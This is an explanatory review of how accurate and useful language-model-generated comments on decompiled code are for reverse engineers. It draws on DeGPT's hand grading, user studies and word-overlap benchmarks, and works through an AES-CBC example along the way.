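# Language-model comments on decompiled code: their accuracy and their value to reverse engineers

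## What compilation removes and what a comment can restore

Software reverse engineering means finding out what a program does when its source code is not available. Most of it is security work, such as determining what a piece of malware steals or investigating a suspected vulnerability in a closed-source commercial product. Analysts start with a binary, a file of machine code that is very hard for people to read. They work out what the code does piece by piece and record their findings as names and comments in the tool that displays it.

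Many of them now get a first draft of those notes from a large language model. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 48 published studies, places one of the earliest such experiments in 2022. Researchers have since used models to name variables and functions and to explain code in plain language. The explanations read well, but their accuracy is hard to check because the analyst doesn't have the developer's own explanation to compare them with.

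### From source code to pseudocode

A C programmer names functions and variables, declares the type of data each variable holds, and writes comments for colleagues. A compiler translates this text into machine code. It always discards the comments before translating, because they have no effect on what the program does. It can keep the names and types by storing them in the binary as symbols for debugging. But developers often remove these symbols before release to shrink the file or hide how the program works, as Chen, Sun and colleagues explain in *ReCopilot* (2025), a paper on a language model for binary analysis. The resulting file is called a stripped binary.

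Compilation also removes some of the program's original structure. Machine code has addresses and numbers but no records with named fields, so a field becomes a distance in bytes from the start of its record. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster, often by inlining, which copies the body of a small function into the place that called it and leaves no separate function. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, call compilation lossy and list variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the losses.

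Two kinds of tool run the process backwards. A disassembler writes the machine code out as readable processor instructions, one per line. A loop that combines two runs of sixteen bytes would look roughly like this on an ordinary PC:

```
next:  mov  dl, [rcx+rax]
       xor  [rbp+rax], dl
       inc  rax
       cmp  rax, 16
       jne  next
```

Here `rax`, `rcx` and `rbp` are registers, which are storage slots inside the processor, and `dl` is one byte of another register. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Disassembly stays very close to the binary, but a real program has many thousands of such lines.

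A decompiler goes further and produces C-like text called pseudocode. Abusabha and Hwang describe the stages of traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays (IDA Pro's decompiler). The tool disassembles the code, converts it into a simpler internal language and works out which blocks of instructions can follow which. It then traces how values move, infers types from how the code uses them, and rebuilds loops and conditions. The five lines above become a single `for` loop. Where no evidence of a name remains, the decompiler prints a placeholder, such as `a1` for the first argument, `v3` for a variable, or `sub_1909` for the function that starts at hexadecimal address 1909.

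### One function, before and after

Chen and colleagues print both versions of `sub_1909`, which comes from *tiny AES c*, a small public-domain encryption library. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes under a secret key. Used on each block separately, it turns equal blocks into equal output, and that leaks patterns. Programs therefore chain the blocks. In cipher block chaining, or CBC, the program XORs each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

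Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

P stands for plaintext, C for ciphertext, E for encryption under the key and ⊕ for XOR. The first block has no predecessor, so the caller supplies a starting block C₀, the initialisation vector or IV. `sub_1909` applies this formula to a whole buffer. These are its main lines, beside the source:

| Pseudocode from the stripped binary | Source code |
|---|---|
| `sub_1909(__int64 a1, __int64 a2, unsigned __int64 a3)` | `AES_CBC_encrypt_buffer(struct AES_ctx *ctx, uint8_t *buf, size_t length)` |
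| `v3 = (_OWORD *)(a1 + 176);` | `uint8_t *Iv = ctx->Iv;` |
| `for ( j = 0LL; j != 16; ++j ) *((_BYTE *)v7 + j) ^= *((_BYTE *)v3 + j);` | `XorWithIv(buf, Iv);` |
| `v9 = a2 + i; sub_14F7(v9, a1);` | `Cipher((state_t*)buf, ctx->RoundKey);` |
| `v3 = v7;` | `Iv = buf;` |
| `*(_OWORD *)(a1 + 176) = *v3;` | `/* store Iv in ctx for next call */ memcpy(ctx->Iv, Iv, AES_BLOCKLEN);` |

A reader who has the source can understand the function from its name. Without the source, the reader must recover several things that compilation removed. The compiler inlined the function `XorWithIv`, leaving only a loop. The record `ctx`, which holds the expanded key followed by the IV, has become a plain integer, `a1`. The reference to its key field has disappeared because the key is at the start of the record and so has the same address, and the call to `sub_14F7` shows only `a1`.

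The decompiler also adds some clutter, such as `v7` and `v9`, which hold the same address. *DeGPT* (Hu, Liang and Chen, 2024) lists redundant variables among the faults of decompiler output, along with meaningless names and missing comments on the code's purpose. In another figure of the ReCopilot paper, the decompiled function `sub_14F7` has five parameters, while the original `Cipher` has two.

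### How far the function alone takes a reader

The decompiled code keeps all the arithmetic, and a reader can infer a good deal from it. The outer loop moves through `a2` 16 bytes at a time until it has covered `a3` bytes, so `a2` is a buffer and `a3` is its length. The inner loop XORs the current block with the 16 bytes at `v3`. The code then passes the block to `sub_14F7`, and `v3 = v7` causes the processed block to be XORed into the next one.

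If `sub_14F7` overwrites the block in place, this is CBC encryption, because decryption would call the cipher first and XOR afterwards. The last line copies the final block back to `a1 + 176`, where a later call can use it to continue the chain. Chen and colleagues infer from the function only that 16 bytes of data sit at offset 176, but the order of the lines seems to justify the stronger inference that those bytes are the chaining value.

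None of this identifies the cipher, because several ciphers work on 16-byte blocks and all the encryption happens inside `sub_14F7`. The one clue in `sub_1909` itself is the number 176. AES first expands the key into a series of round keys, one for each round of scrambling and one extra at the start. cpancover's *tiny AES c aes c*, a copy of an older version of the library's source file, shows that a 128-bit key means 10 rounds and expands to 4 × (10 + 1) = 44 four-byte words, or 176 bytes. Keys of 192 and 256 bits would need 208 and 240 bytes. Somebody who knows AES and sees 176 unexplained bytes followed by a 16-byte chaining value will immediately think of AES with a 128-bit key.

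It is still a guess, because RC6, a finalist in the competition that produced AES, also encrypts 16-byte blocks and, in its usual 20-round form, expands the key to 44 four-byte words. To check, a reader has to open `sub_14F7` and follow it to a 256-byte substitution table that begins 63 7c 77 7b. That table and the ten rounds leave little doubt that the cipher is AES.

A language model is in much the same position. If it sees only `sub_1909` and answers "AES-128 in CBC mode", it is right, but it bases the answer on the function's resemblance to code in its training data, not on proof in the function itself. Chen and colleagues therefore also put the neighbouring functions into the prompt, along the call chain from `sub_1ABB` through `sub_1909` to `sub_14F7`. AES is also an easy example because public copies of it are everywhere. A company's private protocol has no well-known table for a model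 to recognise. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of people reverse engineering with a model's help, reports that the quality of the model's answers dropped on novel code and on large code.

### Names, summaries and line comments

An annotation is anything that a person or a model adds to recovered code to help a reader. It can be a name or a type in place of a placeholder. It can be a function-level comment, which summarises what a whole function does, or an instruction-level comment, which stands beside one line. Function summaries were the model feature that practitioners most often reported using when Basque and colleagues surveyed them. For `sub_1909`, a good analyst might write the first three of these annotations, and nobody needs the fourth:

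| Annotation | Text | Evidence it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | `aes128_cbc_encrypt` | The loop for "CBC encrypt"; `sub_14F7` and the number 176 for "AES-128" |
| Function-level comment | Encrypts the buffer `a2` in place with AES-128 in CBC mode. `a1` points to the expanded key, followed by the chaining value. `a3` is the length in bytes and must be a multiple of 16. | Mostly the function itself; `sub_14F7` for the cipher and the key |
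| Useful instruction-level comment, at `v3 = (_OWORD *)(a1 + 176)` | Chaining value: the IV on the first call, afterwards the last ciphertext block. | The whole function, above all its last line |
| Trivial instruction-level comment, at the same line | Sets `v3` to `a1` plus 176. | The line itself |

The two instruction-level comments are on the same line, and both are true. Writing the useful one requires connecting the first line of the function with the last, 12 lines down. The trivial one restates C in English, which doesn't help anyone who can read pseudocode, and a screen full of such comments spreads the lines of code farther apart.

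The function requires `a3` to be a multiple of 16, but the pseudocode doesn't check this. The loop compares `i` with the length only at the start of each block, so given 20 bytes, the function processes two full blocks and overwrites 12 bytes beyond the end of the data. The README of *tiny AES c* tells users to supply buffers in multiples of 16 bytes and warns that the library has no protection against out-of-bounds access. For someone hunting vulnerabilities, the missing check may well be the most valuable fact about the function, but the developer's comment inside it is about storing the IV for the next call.

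A model could easily write the opposite, that the code "pads the last block to 16 bytes". This would be a hallucination, because the code adds no padding, and it would steer the analyst away from the flaw. It would also sound plausible, since CBC encryption needs complete blocks and many programs pad them.

### Truth, added information and the analyst's performance

Analysts usually move around a binary rather than reading it from top to bottom. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that describes the work as a cycle of exploring, forming hypotheses and validating them. In the paper's own comparison of people with AI systems, the people kept returning to functions they had already seen. An analyst who lands on `sub_1909` might notice the 16-byte steps and the XOR, suspect a chained cipher, and open `sub_14F7` to check. After finding the table there,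 the analyst renames both functions and goes back up to `sub_1ABB`, where the new names now appear in the calls and make the next guess easier. A model's comment gives the analyst a ready-made hypothesis, which saves a detour if it is right, but if it is wrong and the analyst accepts it, the resulting name is misleading in the calling functions too.

A comment can be judged on whether it is true, whether it adds anything to what the code already shows, and whether it helps the analyst do better. The trivial comment in the table is true but adds nothing. The remark about padding would add a good deal if it were true, but it is false. The function-level comment is both true and informative. It might still do little for an expert who recognised the 176 at sight, while saving a novice a long search.

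Studies also need different methods to measure a comment's truth, what it adds, and its effect on the analyst. To test truth, researchers have to check the comment against the code. To judge what it adds, they have to consider how much the reader could already see. To measure its effect, they have to compare people working on a program with and without the help. The results may not agree. Basque and colleagues found that the names, comments and types recovered with a model were more often unhelpful than helpful, but in the same experiment novices with a model understood the programs at roughly twice the rate of novices without one, while experts gained almost nothing.

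Checking by hand is slow, so many evaluations score a model's comment by its similarity to a reference text, the developer's original comment. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) compares twelve such automatic metrics with the judgement of human experts. If the reference text for `sub_1909` were the developer's comment inside the function, a model would score higher for mentioning that the function stores the IV for the next call, but would get no credit for the warning about the 12 overwritten bytes.

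## DeGPT comments graded for truth and usefulness

Hu and colleagues made an early attempt to grade a model's comments by hand when they presented DeGPT in February 2024. DeGPT sends Ghidra's pseudocode to a language model and returns a version with a simpler structure, comments and new variable names. The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the scores are out of date. The grading is still relevant because it judges whether a comment is true separately from whether it is useful.

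### Three roles and a Fibonacci function

DeGPT divides the work among a referee, an advisor and an operator. Hu and colleagues demonstrate these roles on a small recursive Fibonacci function, which is also the test case in their released code. Ghidra's version of the function calls the parameter `param_1` and has two needless variables, `iVar1` and `iVar2`. It keeps the name `Fibon` because this binary still contains its function names.

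The referee prompts the model to decide whether the code needs simplification, comments and renaming, and accepts only yes or no for each. For `Fibon`, all three answers are yes. This step is meant to avoid unnecessary edits, and in a trial on 100 functions it cut the amount of text sent to and from the model by 21.9%.

The advisor then puts the jobs in order and sends a fixed prompt for each. Simplification comes before renaming, because otherwise the model names variables and then deletes them. When Hu and colleagues reversed that order on 50 functions, 60 of 313 newly named variables disappeared. Commenting also comes before renaming, so that the model can use the comments when choosing names. In another trial on 50 functions, this raised the share of names that matched the developer's from 22.1% to 28.9%. Presumably a false comment can also lead to worse names. The prompt for comments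 is just a request to add "code comments" to the snippet, with no instruction to explain the code's purpose or to leave obvious lines alone.

The operator checks the edited code and accepts or refuses it. For `Fibon`, the result looks like this:

| Ghidra's output | After DeGPT |
|---|---|
| `int Fibon(int param_1)` | `int calculateFibonacci(int n)` |
| `iVar2 = 1;` and, at the end, `return iVar2;` | `return 1;` |
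| `iVar1 = Fibon(param_1 + -1);` `iVar2 = Fibon(param_1 + -2);` `iVar2 = iVar2 + iVar1;` | `return calculateFibonacci(n - 1) + calculateFibonacci(n - 2);` |
| No comments | A header with a description, the parameter and the return value, plus a note on each of the two branches |

The code is shorter and clearly easier to read, but the comments are less useful. The header describes the function as calculating Fibonacci numbers, which readers could already tell from the name `Fibon`. The comment on the first branch, "Fibonacci for 1 and 2 are both 1", nearly repeats the line below it.

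### What the operator's check can catch

The operator uses a program analysis called Micro Snippet Semantic Calculation, or MSSC, to compare the code before and after an edit. MSSC gives every variable a random number, the same one in both versions, then follows each path through the function and updates the numbers line by line. For a call to another function, it records the call and its arguments and uses another random number as the result, without analyzing the called function. The two versions must make the same calls, return the same value and leave the same values in any variables that outlive the function.

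Suppose `param_1` is assigned 700. On the recursive path, the original version calls `Fibon` with 699 and 698. If those calls are assigned the results 31 and 58, the function adds them in `iVar2` and returns 89. The simplified version makes the same two calls and returns 89 directly, so the operator accepts it. If the model had subtracted 3 instead of 2 in the second call, the recorded arguments would differ and the operator would reject the edit.

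The model's edits needed this supervision. The referee recommended simplification for 606 of the 620 functions in the test set, and the operator rejected 133 of the edits, or 21.9%. Hu and colleagues then checked 80 of the operator's decisions by hand and agreed with 67. Ten of the 27 rejections were false alarms, and 3 of the 53 accepted edits changed the code's behaviour. Because DeGPT writes its comments after simplifying, a comment written after such an edit can describe the edited code accurately and still be false about the binary.

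The referee recommended comments for 557 functions, and the operator accepted the result for 555 of them, or 99.6%. This is the share of functions whose code the model left unchanged when it added comments. It doesn't measure whether the comments were accurate, because a comment has no effect on what the code does and so gives MSSC nothing to compare. The operator rejected the other two results because the model had changed the code while adding its comments. It would have accepted a comment wrongly saying that `Fibon` sorts a list, as long as the code stayed the same.

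### Grading by hand

To find out whether the comments were true, Hu and colleagues had to read them. They used two measures:

correct rate = correct comments ÷ all comments

non-trivial rate = non-trivial correct comments ÷ correct comments

Trivial comments are again those that only restate a line, such as "set a to 1" for `a=1`. All others count as non-trivial.

The 620 functions came from four sources: 310 from Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools; 170 from solutions to exercises on the programming site LeetCode; 100 from AudioFlux, an audio-processing library; and 40 from Mirai, a virus that infects internet-connected devices such as cameras. Hu and colleagues compiled the code with optimisation on and decompiled it both with and without symbols. For each condition, they graded the comments for all the Mirai functions and for a separate random sample of 50 functions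 from each of the other sources, about 190 functions per condition.

The last column multiplies the two rates for stripped code:

| Source | Correct, with symbols | Correct, stripped | Non-trivial, with symbols | Non-trivial, stripped | True and informative, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 98.7% | 100% | 64.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Mirai | 99.4% | 96.8% | 71.6% | 36.7% | 35.5% |
| Coreutils | 98.9% | 100% | 62.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
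| AudioFlux | 99.6% | 100% | 53.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Average | 99.2% | 99.2% | 62.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

Almost every comment was true, and stripping the binaries did not change average accuracy, but it made the comments much less informative. On stripped code, about 38% of all comments were both true and informative (0.992 × 0.381), and roughly 61% were true but trivial. The paper's abstract gives the informative share only for binaries with symbols, 62.9%.

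Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing symbols, which had given the model something to write about. That seems right, but it also suggests that the 62.9% is too high. A comment that turns the name `Fibon`, which stripping removes, into a sentence counts as non-trivial because it goes beyond the line beside it, even though the analyst could already read the name.

The high rate of correct comments should also be read with caution, because a comment that only restates a line of C is unlikely to be wrong. Comments that interpret the code are riskier. On stripped code, an average of 0.8% of comments were false and 37.8% were true and informative. If all the false comments were attempts at interpretation, about 2% of such attempts failed. For Mirai, the figures were 3.2% and 35.5%, which gives a failure rate of about 8%. Mirai was the only malware in the set and the only source for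 which the graders found any false comments on stripped code. Forty functions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a false comment could do real damage in malware analysis.

GPT-3.5 may have memorized the source code of the LeetCode solutions and Coreutils, which are widely available online. It could not have memorized AudioFlux, because the library dates from 2023 and the model's training data ended in September 2021, yet its comments on AudioFlux were just as accurate as the others. AudioFlux is an imperfect test of stripped code, though, because some of the functions came from a shared library, a file of code that other programs call by name, and stripping doesn't remove those public names. This may be why AudioFlux had the smallest drop in the non-trivial rate.

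All these percentages depend on the judgement of DeGPT's developers. The DeGPT paper doesn't define a correct comment, or report how many comments were graded or how often two graders agreed. The line between trivial and non-trivial comments is also unclear, as the note about 1 and 2 in the Fibonacci example shows.

For each of several side experiments, Hu and colleagues drew a new sample of 50 functions with symbols. Three of these experiments included a run with the same model, decompiler and compiler setting, and the non-trivial rates in those runs were 50.0%, 52.7% and 75.0%. With this much noise, a gap of a few points between two sources is not meaningful. The drop after stripping is more reliable because it averages 25 points and appears in all four sources. It was largest, at 35 points, for Mirai, where the graders read every function instead of a sample.

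Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 didn't obviously improve the comments. On one set of 50 functions with symbols, GPT-4 had a correct rate of 99.4% and a non-trivial rate of 73.6%, compared with 99.1% and 75.0% for GPT-3.5. Perhaps the prompt limited the results, since it invited comments on everything. When Hu and colleagues replaced the three roles with a single request to make the code simpler and more readable, the model commented on only 160 of the 620 functions. DeGPT's procedure produced far more comments, but nobody graded the comments on those 160 functions to see whether they were better.

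### What the users thought, and what they could do

Hu and colleagues ran two user studies, both on binaries with symbols. The twelve participants in the rating study were four professionals with more than four years of reverse engineering experience, four engineers with about two years on average, and four programmers who knew the basics. Each compared ten functions before and after DeGPT processed them and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral.

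The professionals gave DeGPT's version an average of 7.9 when asked whether it had more meaningful and helpful comments than the original, and the two less experienced groups gave it 9.5. These scores should be read with caution. Ghidra doesn't explain the code in comments, so almost any sensible comment would beat the original. The participants also knew which version was DeGPT's, because the questions called it "optimized".

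The professionals gave lower scores on all five questions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' experience, which left little for the comments to add. A larger study later found that experts also gained less in measured understanding. All three groups gave their lowest scores for conciseness and natural style, between 7.0 and 8.5. In interviews, participants complained that some of the code had too many detailed comments, more than a programmer would write. Hu and colleagues suggest removing comments from simple statements. Participants would probably have complained more about stripped code, where a much larger share of the comments was trivial.

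The task study measured how well 22 participants could explain the purpose of decompiled code. Each received five snippets of raw decompiler output and five different snippets that DeGPT had processed. The two sets were of similar length, and a snippet that one person saw raw went to someone else in processed form. This design is sensible because it balances out differences between people and between snippets.

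| | Raw output | DeGPT output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 39% | 88% |
| Average time | 1,584 seconds | 840 seconds |

Each side had 110 answers, so about 43 were correct without DeGPT and 97 with it. The times are presumably for a whole set of five snippets, so participants needed a little under three minutes per snippet with DeGPT, instead of more than five. Hu and colleagues don't report the participants' experience, the spread of the results or whether the graders knew which version an answer belonged to. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

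It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the comments, because DeGPT also renamed the variables and simplified the code, and the participants got all three changes together. Any one of them might account for most of the gain. Separating their effects would have required more groups, such as one that saw the raw code with only comments added.

The question favoured the comments because participants had to give a snippet's purpose, which a header comment like the one in the Fibonacci example already states. A participant could copy the comment and be right whenever it was right, without understanding the code. Asking what the function returns for a particular input, or about a missing check, would have tested understanding better.

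The results also don't carry over easily to stripped binaries. The model's comments add less there, which suggests a smaller gain. But people working from the raw output lose the names too, so they might do even worse than 39%, which would leave more room for help. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

### Later tests of DeGPT

Three teams have since run DeGPT again, each to compare it with a tool of its own. None of them graded the comments.

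In *DecLLM*, Wong, Wu and colleagues (2025) aimed to produce decompiled code that would compile. They ran DeGPT on 100 stripped programs from a programming contest, and only 5 of the results recompiled and worked, compared with 9 for a simple set of hand-written rules. This is a harsh test because DeGPT was built to help readers, but one reason for the failures could also affect its comments. DeGPT handles each function separately, so its results can conflict, for instance when it gives one global variable different names in different functions. It also comments on each function without seeing the others, so given the encryption function `sub_1909`, it would not see the cipher inside `sub_14F7`. Hu and colleagues themselves say that including the calling context would likely improve DeGPT.

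Li, Shang and colleagues, in *PseudoFix* (2025), ran DeGPT with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that its renaming and comments had limited effect. Their test can't support the conclusion about comments, because they scored the output on Halstead Effort, a formula that estimates how hard code is to understand from its operators and operands, such as plus signs and variable names. The formula doesn't count comments, so code gets the same score whether its comments are excellent or false. The best-known claim for DeGPT, a 24.4% cut in the "cognitive burden" of reading decompiled code, is based on the same formula, so it doesn't measure the effect of comments either.

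Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most recent of the three comparisons in *FidelityGPT*, using GPT-4o and another set of 620 functions. They checked by hand how well DeGPT repaired the distortions that decompilers introduce. They counted 83% of its fixes as improvements, but only 37% when they left out changes that just made names and types easier to read. They excluded comments from the comparison because their own tool doesn't write any. The 38% for stripped code therefore still comes from a single round of grading, in which DeGPT's own developers graded comments from GPT-3.5.

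In the Fibonacci example, the model called the parameter `n`, while the developer had called it `number`. A newer experiment, in Asjad's *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), bears on whether readers can trust such output. A model chose `n` for a similar function, and Asjad points out that it could have worked out the name from the code or remembered it from the many textbook versions.

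To tell the two apart, Asjad wrote 20 new, unpublished functions and had Claude Sonnet 5 rename and comment the decompiled code. Asjad then gave the model the same functions with the placeholder names scrambled, so that a loop might test one variable and increase another. Scrambling changed the new names' similarity to the originals by only 0.001, on a scale where normal output scored 0.072 above chance. The model may have relied on the loops, arithmetic and constants, which were still in the scrambled code. Asjad scored the names but didn't check whether the comments were true. A second language model, acting as judge, rated the output as highly readable in both cases, so a reader would have had no warning that the input was damaged.

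## Benchmarks that compare model summaries with developers' comments

Grading comments by hand limited Hu and colleagues to about 190 functions per condition. Automatic scoring can cover thousands, but it needs a reference text for each function. Researchers use the comments that developers write above some functions in open-source software. They compile the software themselves, so they can trace each of these functions in the binary back to its comment.

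### Pairing functions with comments

In *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023), Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues built CAPYBARA, an early dataset of this kind. They started from an existing collection of C projects that matched each function's source code with Ghidra's pseudocode, both with symbols and stripped of them. They looked for a comment directly above each function in the source. Because C has no single standard for such comments, they wrote rules to find the sentence that summarises the function, such as the first sentence after the tag `@brief`. They threw out comments that were very short or very long, were not in English, or contained web links or notes such as "FIXME".

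Only about 215,000 of the 2.1 million decompiled functions with symbols had a usable comment. The stripped set shrank from 415,000 functions to about 14,000. It started smaller because Ghidra has trouble finding function boundaries without symbols, and because researchers can't match a stripped function to its source by name.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues give the example of `rtp_sess_ssrc`, a function from a library that handles RTP, a protocol for sending audio and video over a network. The developer's comment is "Get the Synchronizing source for an RTP/RTCP Socket", which refers to a number that identifies the sender of a stream. After stripping, the function is named `FUN_00100d30`. It returns 0 if its argument is 0, and otherwise the number stored four bytes after the address in the argument. Nothing in the stripped code identifies RTP or a socket, so a model that sees only this code can't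 work out the developer's comment.

*Binary Code Summarization* (Jin et al., 2023) uses the same approach on a larger scale. Its benchmark, BinSum, pairs 557,664 functions with developers' comments.

### Counting shared words

The usual scores come from research on machine translation and text summarisation. They count the words, or runs of words, that two texts have in common. BLEU-4 uses runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, pₙ is the share of runs in the model's summary that also occur in the reference text:

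BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 for a summary at least as long as the reference text and e^(1 − r/c) for a shorter one, where r and c are the word counts of the reference text and the summary. Without the penalty, a model could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference text.

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The length of that sequence divided by the length of the summary is the precision, P. Divided by the length of the reference text, it is the recall, R. The score combines the two, with β setting the balance:

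ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (R + β²P)

METEOR matches single words, and it also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. Here P and R are the shares of matched words in the summary and the reference text:

METEOR = (1 − γ × frag^β) × PR ÷ (αP + (1 − α)R)

The term frag is the number of unbroken runs of matched words divided by the number of matched words, so scattered matches lower the score. The Greek letters are fixed settings.

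Suppose the reference text is "Encrypts a buffer with AES in CBC mode" and a model writes "Decrypts a buffer with AES in CBC mode". Seven of the eight words match, along with six of the seven two-word runs, five of the six three-word runs and four of the five four-word runs. The texts are equally long, so BP is 1:

BLEU-4 = (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

The summary gets 0.84 even though it is wrong about what the function does. Another model might correctly write "Performs CBC encryption of the data using AES". This shares the words "CBC" and "AES" with the reference text but no run of two or more words, so its BLEU-4 is zero. Researchers often smooth the formula so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose a method that adds 1 to the number of matches and to the number of runs for lengths two to four.

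| Summary | True? | BLEU-4 | BLEU-4, smoothed | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypts a buffer with AES in CBC mode | No | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Performs CBC encryption of the data using AES | Yes | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The METEOR column uses the common settings γ = 0.5 and β = 3. METEOR matches "encryption" with "Encrypts" because they have the same stem, but this barely raises the true summary's score. Papers usually multiply BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L by 100, so 0.84 appears as 84.

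### The effect of stripping

To see how much the missing symbols matter, Al-Kaswan and colleagues took CodeT5, a small language model for source code, and trained it further on CAPYBARA. They called the result BinT5 and trained a separate version for each kind of input:

| Input | BLEU-4 | Summaries identical to the reference text | BLEU-4 without near-duplicate functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 60.83 | 52.19% | 45.86 |
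| Pseudocode with symbols | 58.82 | 48.92% | 42.48 |
| The same, without the function's name | 46.99 | 37.12% | not reported |
| The same, without any names | 44.21 | 35.10% | 25.38 |
| Pseudocode from stripped binaries | 11.26 | 1.85% | 7.19 |

Decompiling lowered the score by only two points. Removing all the names lowered it by about 15 more, 12 of them from losing the function's own name. Developers tend to use the same words in a function's name and its comment, as with `rtp` in `rtp_sess_ssrc`, so a model can raise its score by copying words from the name.

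The largest drop, 33 points, came from stripping the binary before decompiling it instead of deleting the names afterwards. Al-Kaswan and colleagues blame Ghidra's mistakes. Many of the stripped functions they looked at broke off after a few instructions, and others had lost effects such as changes to global variables. Abusabha and Hwang also name decompilation errors as a cause of BinT5's weaker results. The stripped dataset also had only about a fifteenth as many examples. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that BinT5 did almost as well with a quarter of the training data, but they didn't report testing it with as little as a fifteenth.

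The top scores are misleadingly high. Almost half of the summaries for pseudocode with symbols matched the developer's comment word for word, which suggests that BinT5 had seen the same comments in training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues examined 25 high-scoring summaries and found a similar summary in the training data for every function, even though they had already removed near-duplicates. They argue that duplicates belong in the test because real binaries contain many copies of the same libraries. This argument is fair for library code, but it hardly applies to a company's private code or new malware.

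Jin and colleagues tested general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. BLEU-4 was zero for most of their samples, so they reported BLEU-1, which counts only single words. They also measured semantic similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and comparing the lists. Stripping cut this similarity score by 55%, from 0.449 to 0.202. In another test, changing only a function's name changed the model's summary.

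Summaries of stripped code could score lower on these benchmarks because they became false or because they stayed true but became less specific, and the score doesn't show which. The hand grading showed that DeGPT's comments stayed true but became less specific.

### Sixteen models on 2,000 functions

The broadest comparison of models is *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, by Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025). They compiled 12 popular C projects, including FFmpeg, Redis and OpenSSL, for the x86, ARM and MIPS processor architectures, and for x64 at four optimisation levels, from `-O0` (largely unoptimised) to `-O3`. They then stripped the binaries, decompiled them with IDA Pro and selected 2,000 functions, each in all seven versions.

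Eight of the models specialised in code, such as Meta's Code Llama, and eight were general models, including Llama 2, Mistral and ChatGPT (`gpt-3.5-turbo-16k`). The newest dates from January 2024, so the scores don't show how well later models perform. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced reverse engineer and gave it one function, without examples or neighbouring functions. Shang and colleagues cut off any input after 4,096 tokens (pieces of words).

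ChatGPT had the best summarisation scores in every version:

| Architecture and optimisation | ChatGPT, BLEU-4 | ChatGPT, METEOR | ChatGPT, ROUGE-L | Average of all 16 models, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x64, `-O0` | 7.69 | 29.50 | 22.09 | 17.69 |
| x64, `-O1` | 7.57 | 29.13 | 21.94 | 17.55 |
| x64, `-O2` | 7.46 | 29.12 | 21.92 | 17.62 |
| x64, `-O3` | 7.40 | 29.07 | 21.76 | 17.42 |
| x86, `-O0` | 7.38 | 28.65 | 21.52 | 17.58 |
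| ARM, `-O0` | 7.80 | 29.48 | 22.48 | 17.86 |
| MIPS, `-O0` | 8.30 | 30.32 | 23.13 | 18.58 |

On unoptimised x64 code, Mixtral came second with a BLEU-4 of 6.41, and the weakest models scored about 3.5. An earlier version of the study, *How Far Have We Gone in Binary Code Understanding* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), covered only x64 code at each project's default optimisation level, where ChatGPT's BLEU-4 was 7.37.

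Optimisation made little difference. ChatGPT's BLEU-4 fell by 0.29, or about 4%, from `-O0` to `-O3`. But the selection of functions probably made the test easier. Each of the 2,000 functions had to exist in every version, so the benchmark leaves out those that optimisation removed. Shang and colleagues could match 93,348 functions with their source at `-O0` but only 43,504 at `-O3`, presumably in part because the compiler had inlined many of the others.

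In the BinT5 experiment, scores varied much more between optimisation levels, from 50.30 at `-O1` to 72.88 at `-O0`. `-O2` scored higher than `-O1`, so the scores didn't fall steadily as optimisation increased. CAPYBARA's projects came with their own build settings, so the levels contain different functions, and some of the variation may arise because some levels had functions that were easier to summarise. The test by Shang and colleagues isolates the effect of optimisation better because it uses the same functions at every level.

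MIPS had the highest scores. Shang and colleagues suggest that its simpler instruction set helps, which is possible, but the models' input was pseudocode, not instructions. More names or strings may have survived in the MIPS versions, and the study doesn't rule this out. Scores did rise with the amount of readable text left in the code, such as error messages, at least until the code exceeded the input limit and was cut off.

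### Reference texts by ChatGPT

Shang and colleagues had planned to use developers' comments as reference texts, but only 14.8% of the functions had any, and some of those comments didn't describe the function's purpose. So they had ChatGPT write the reference texts from the source code. Three experts checked each text against the source. The team dropped a text if at least two experts rejected it and discussed it if only one did.

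Using reference texts written by ChatGPT solves the problem of missing and uninformative comments, and the experts' check makes those texts more trustworthy. However, ChatGPT was also one of the models tested. A model's summaries are likely to share wording with reference texts it wrote, and BLEU-4 rewards shared wording, so ChatGPT's lead may partly reflect its style.

The other half of the study supports this suspicion. When the models had to recover function names, with the developers' original names as the reference, ChatGPT came 13th out of 16 on unoptimised x64 code, and Code Llama did best. Shang and colleagues offer another explanation, that general models are better at writing longer descriptions. This has some support too, since Mixtral and Mistral, both general models, came second and third in BLEU-4. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed to ChatGPT's lead.

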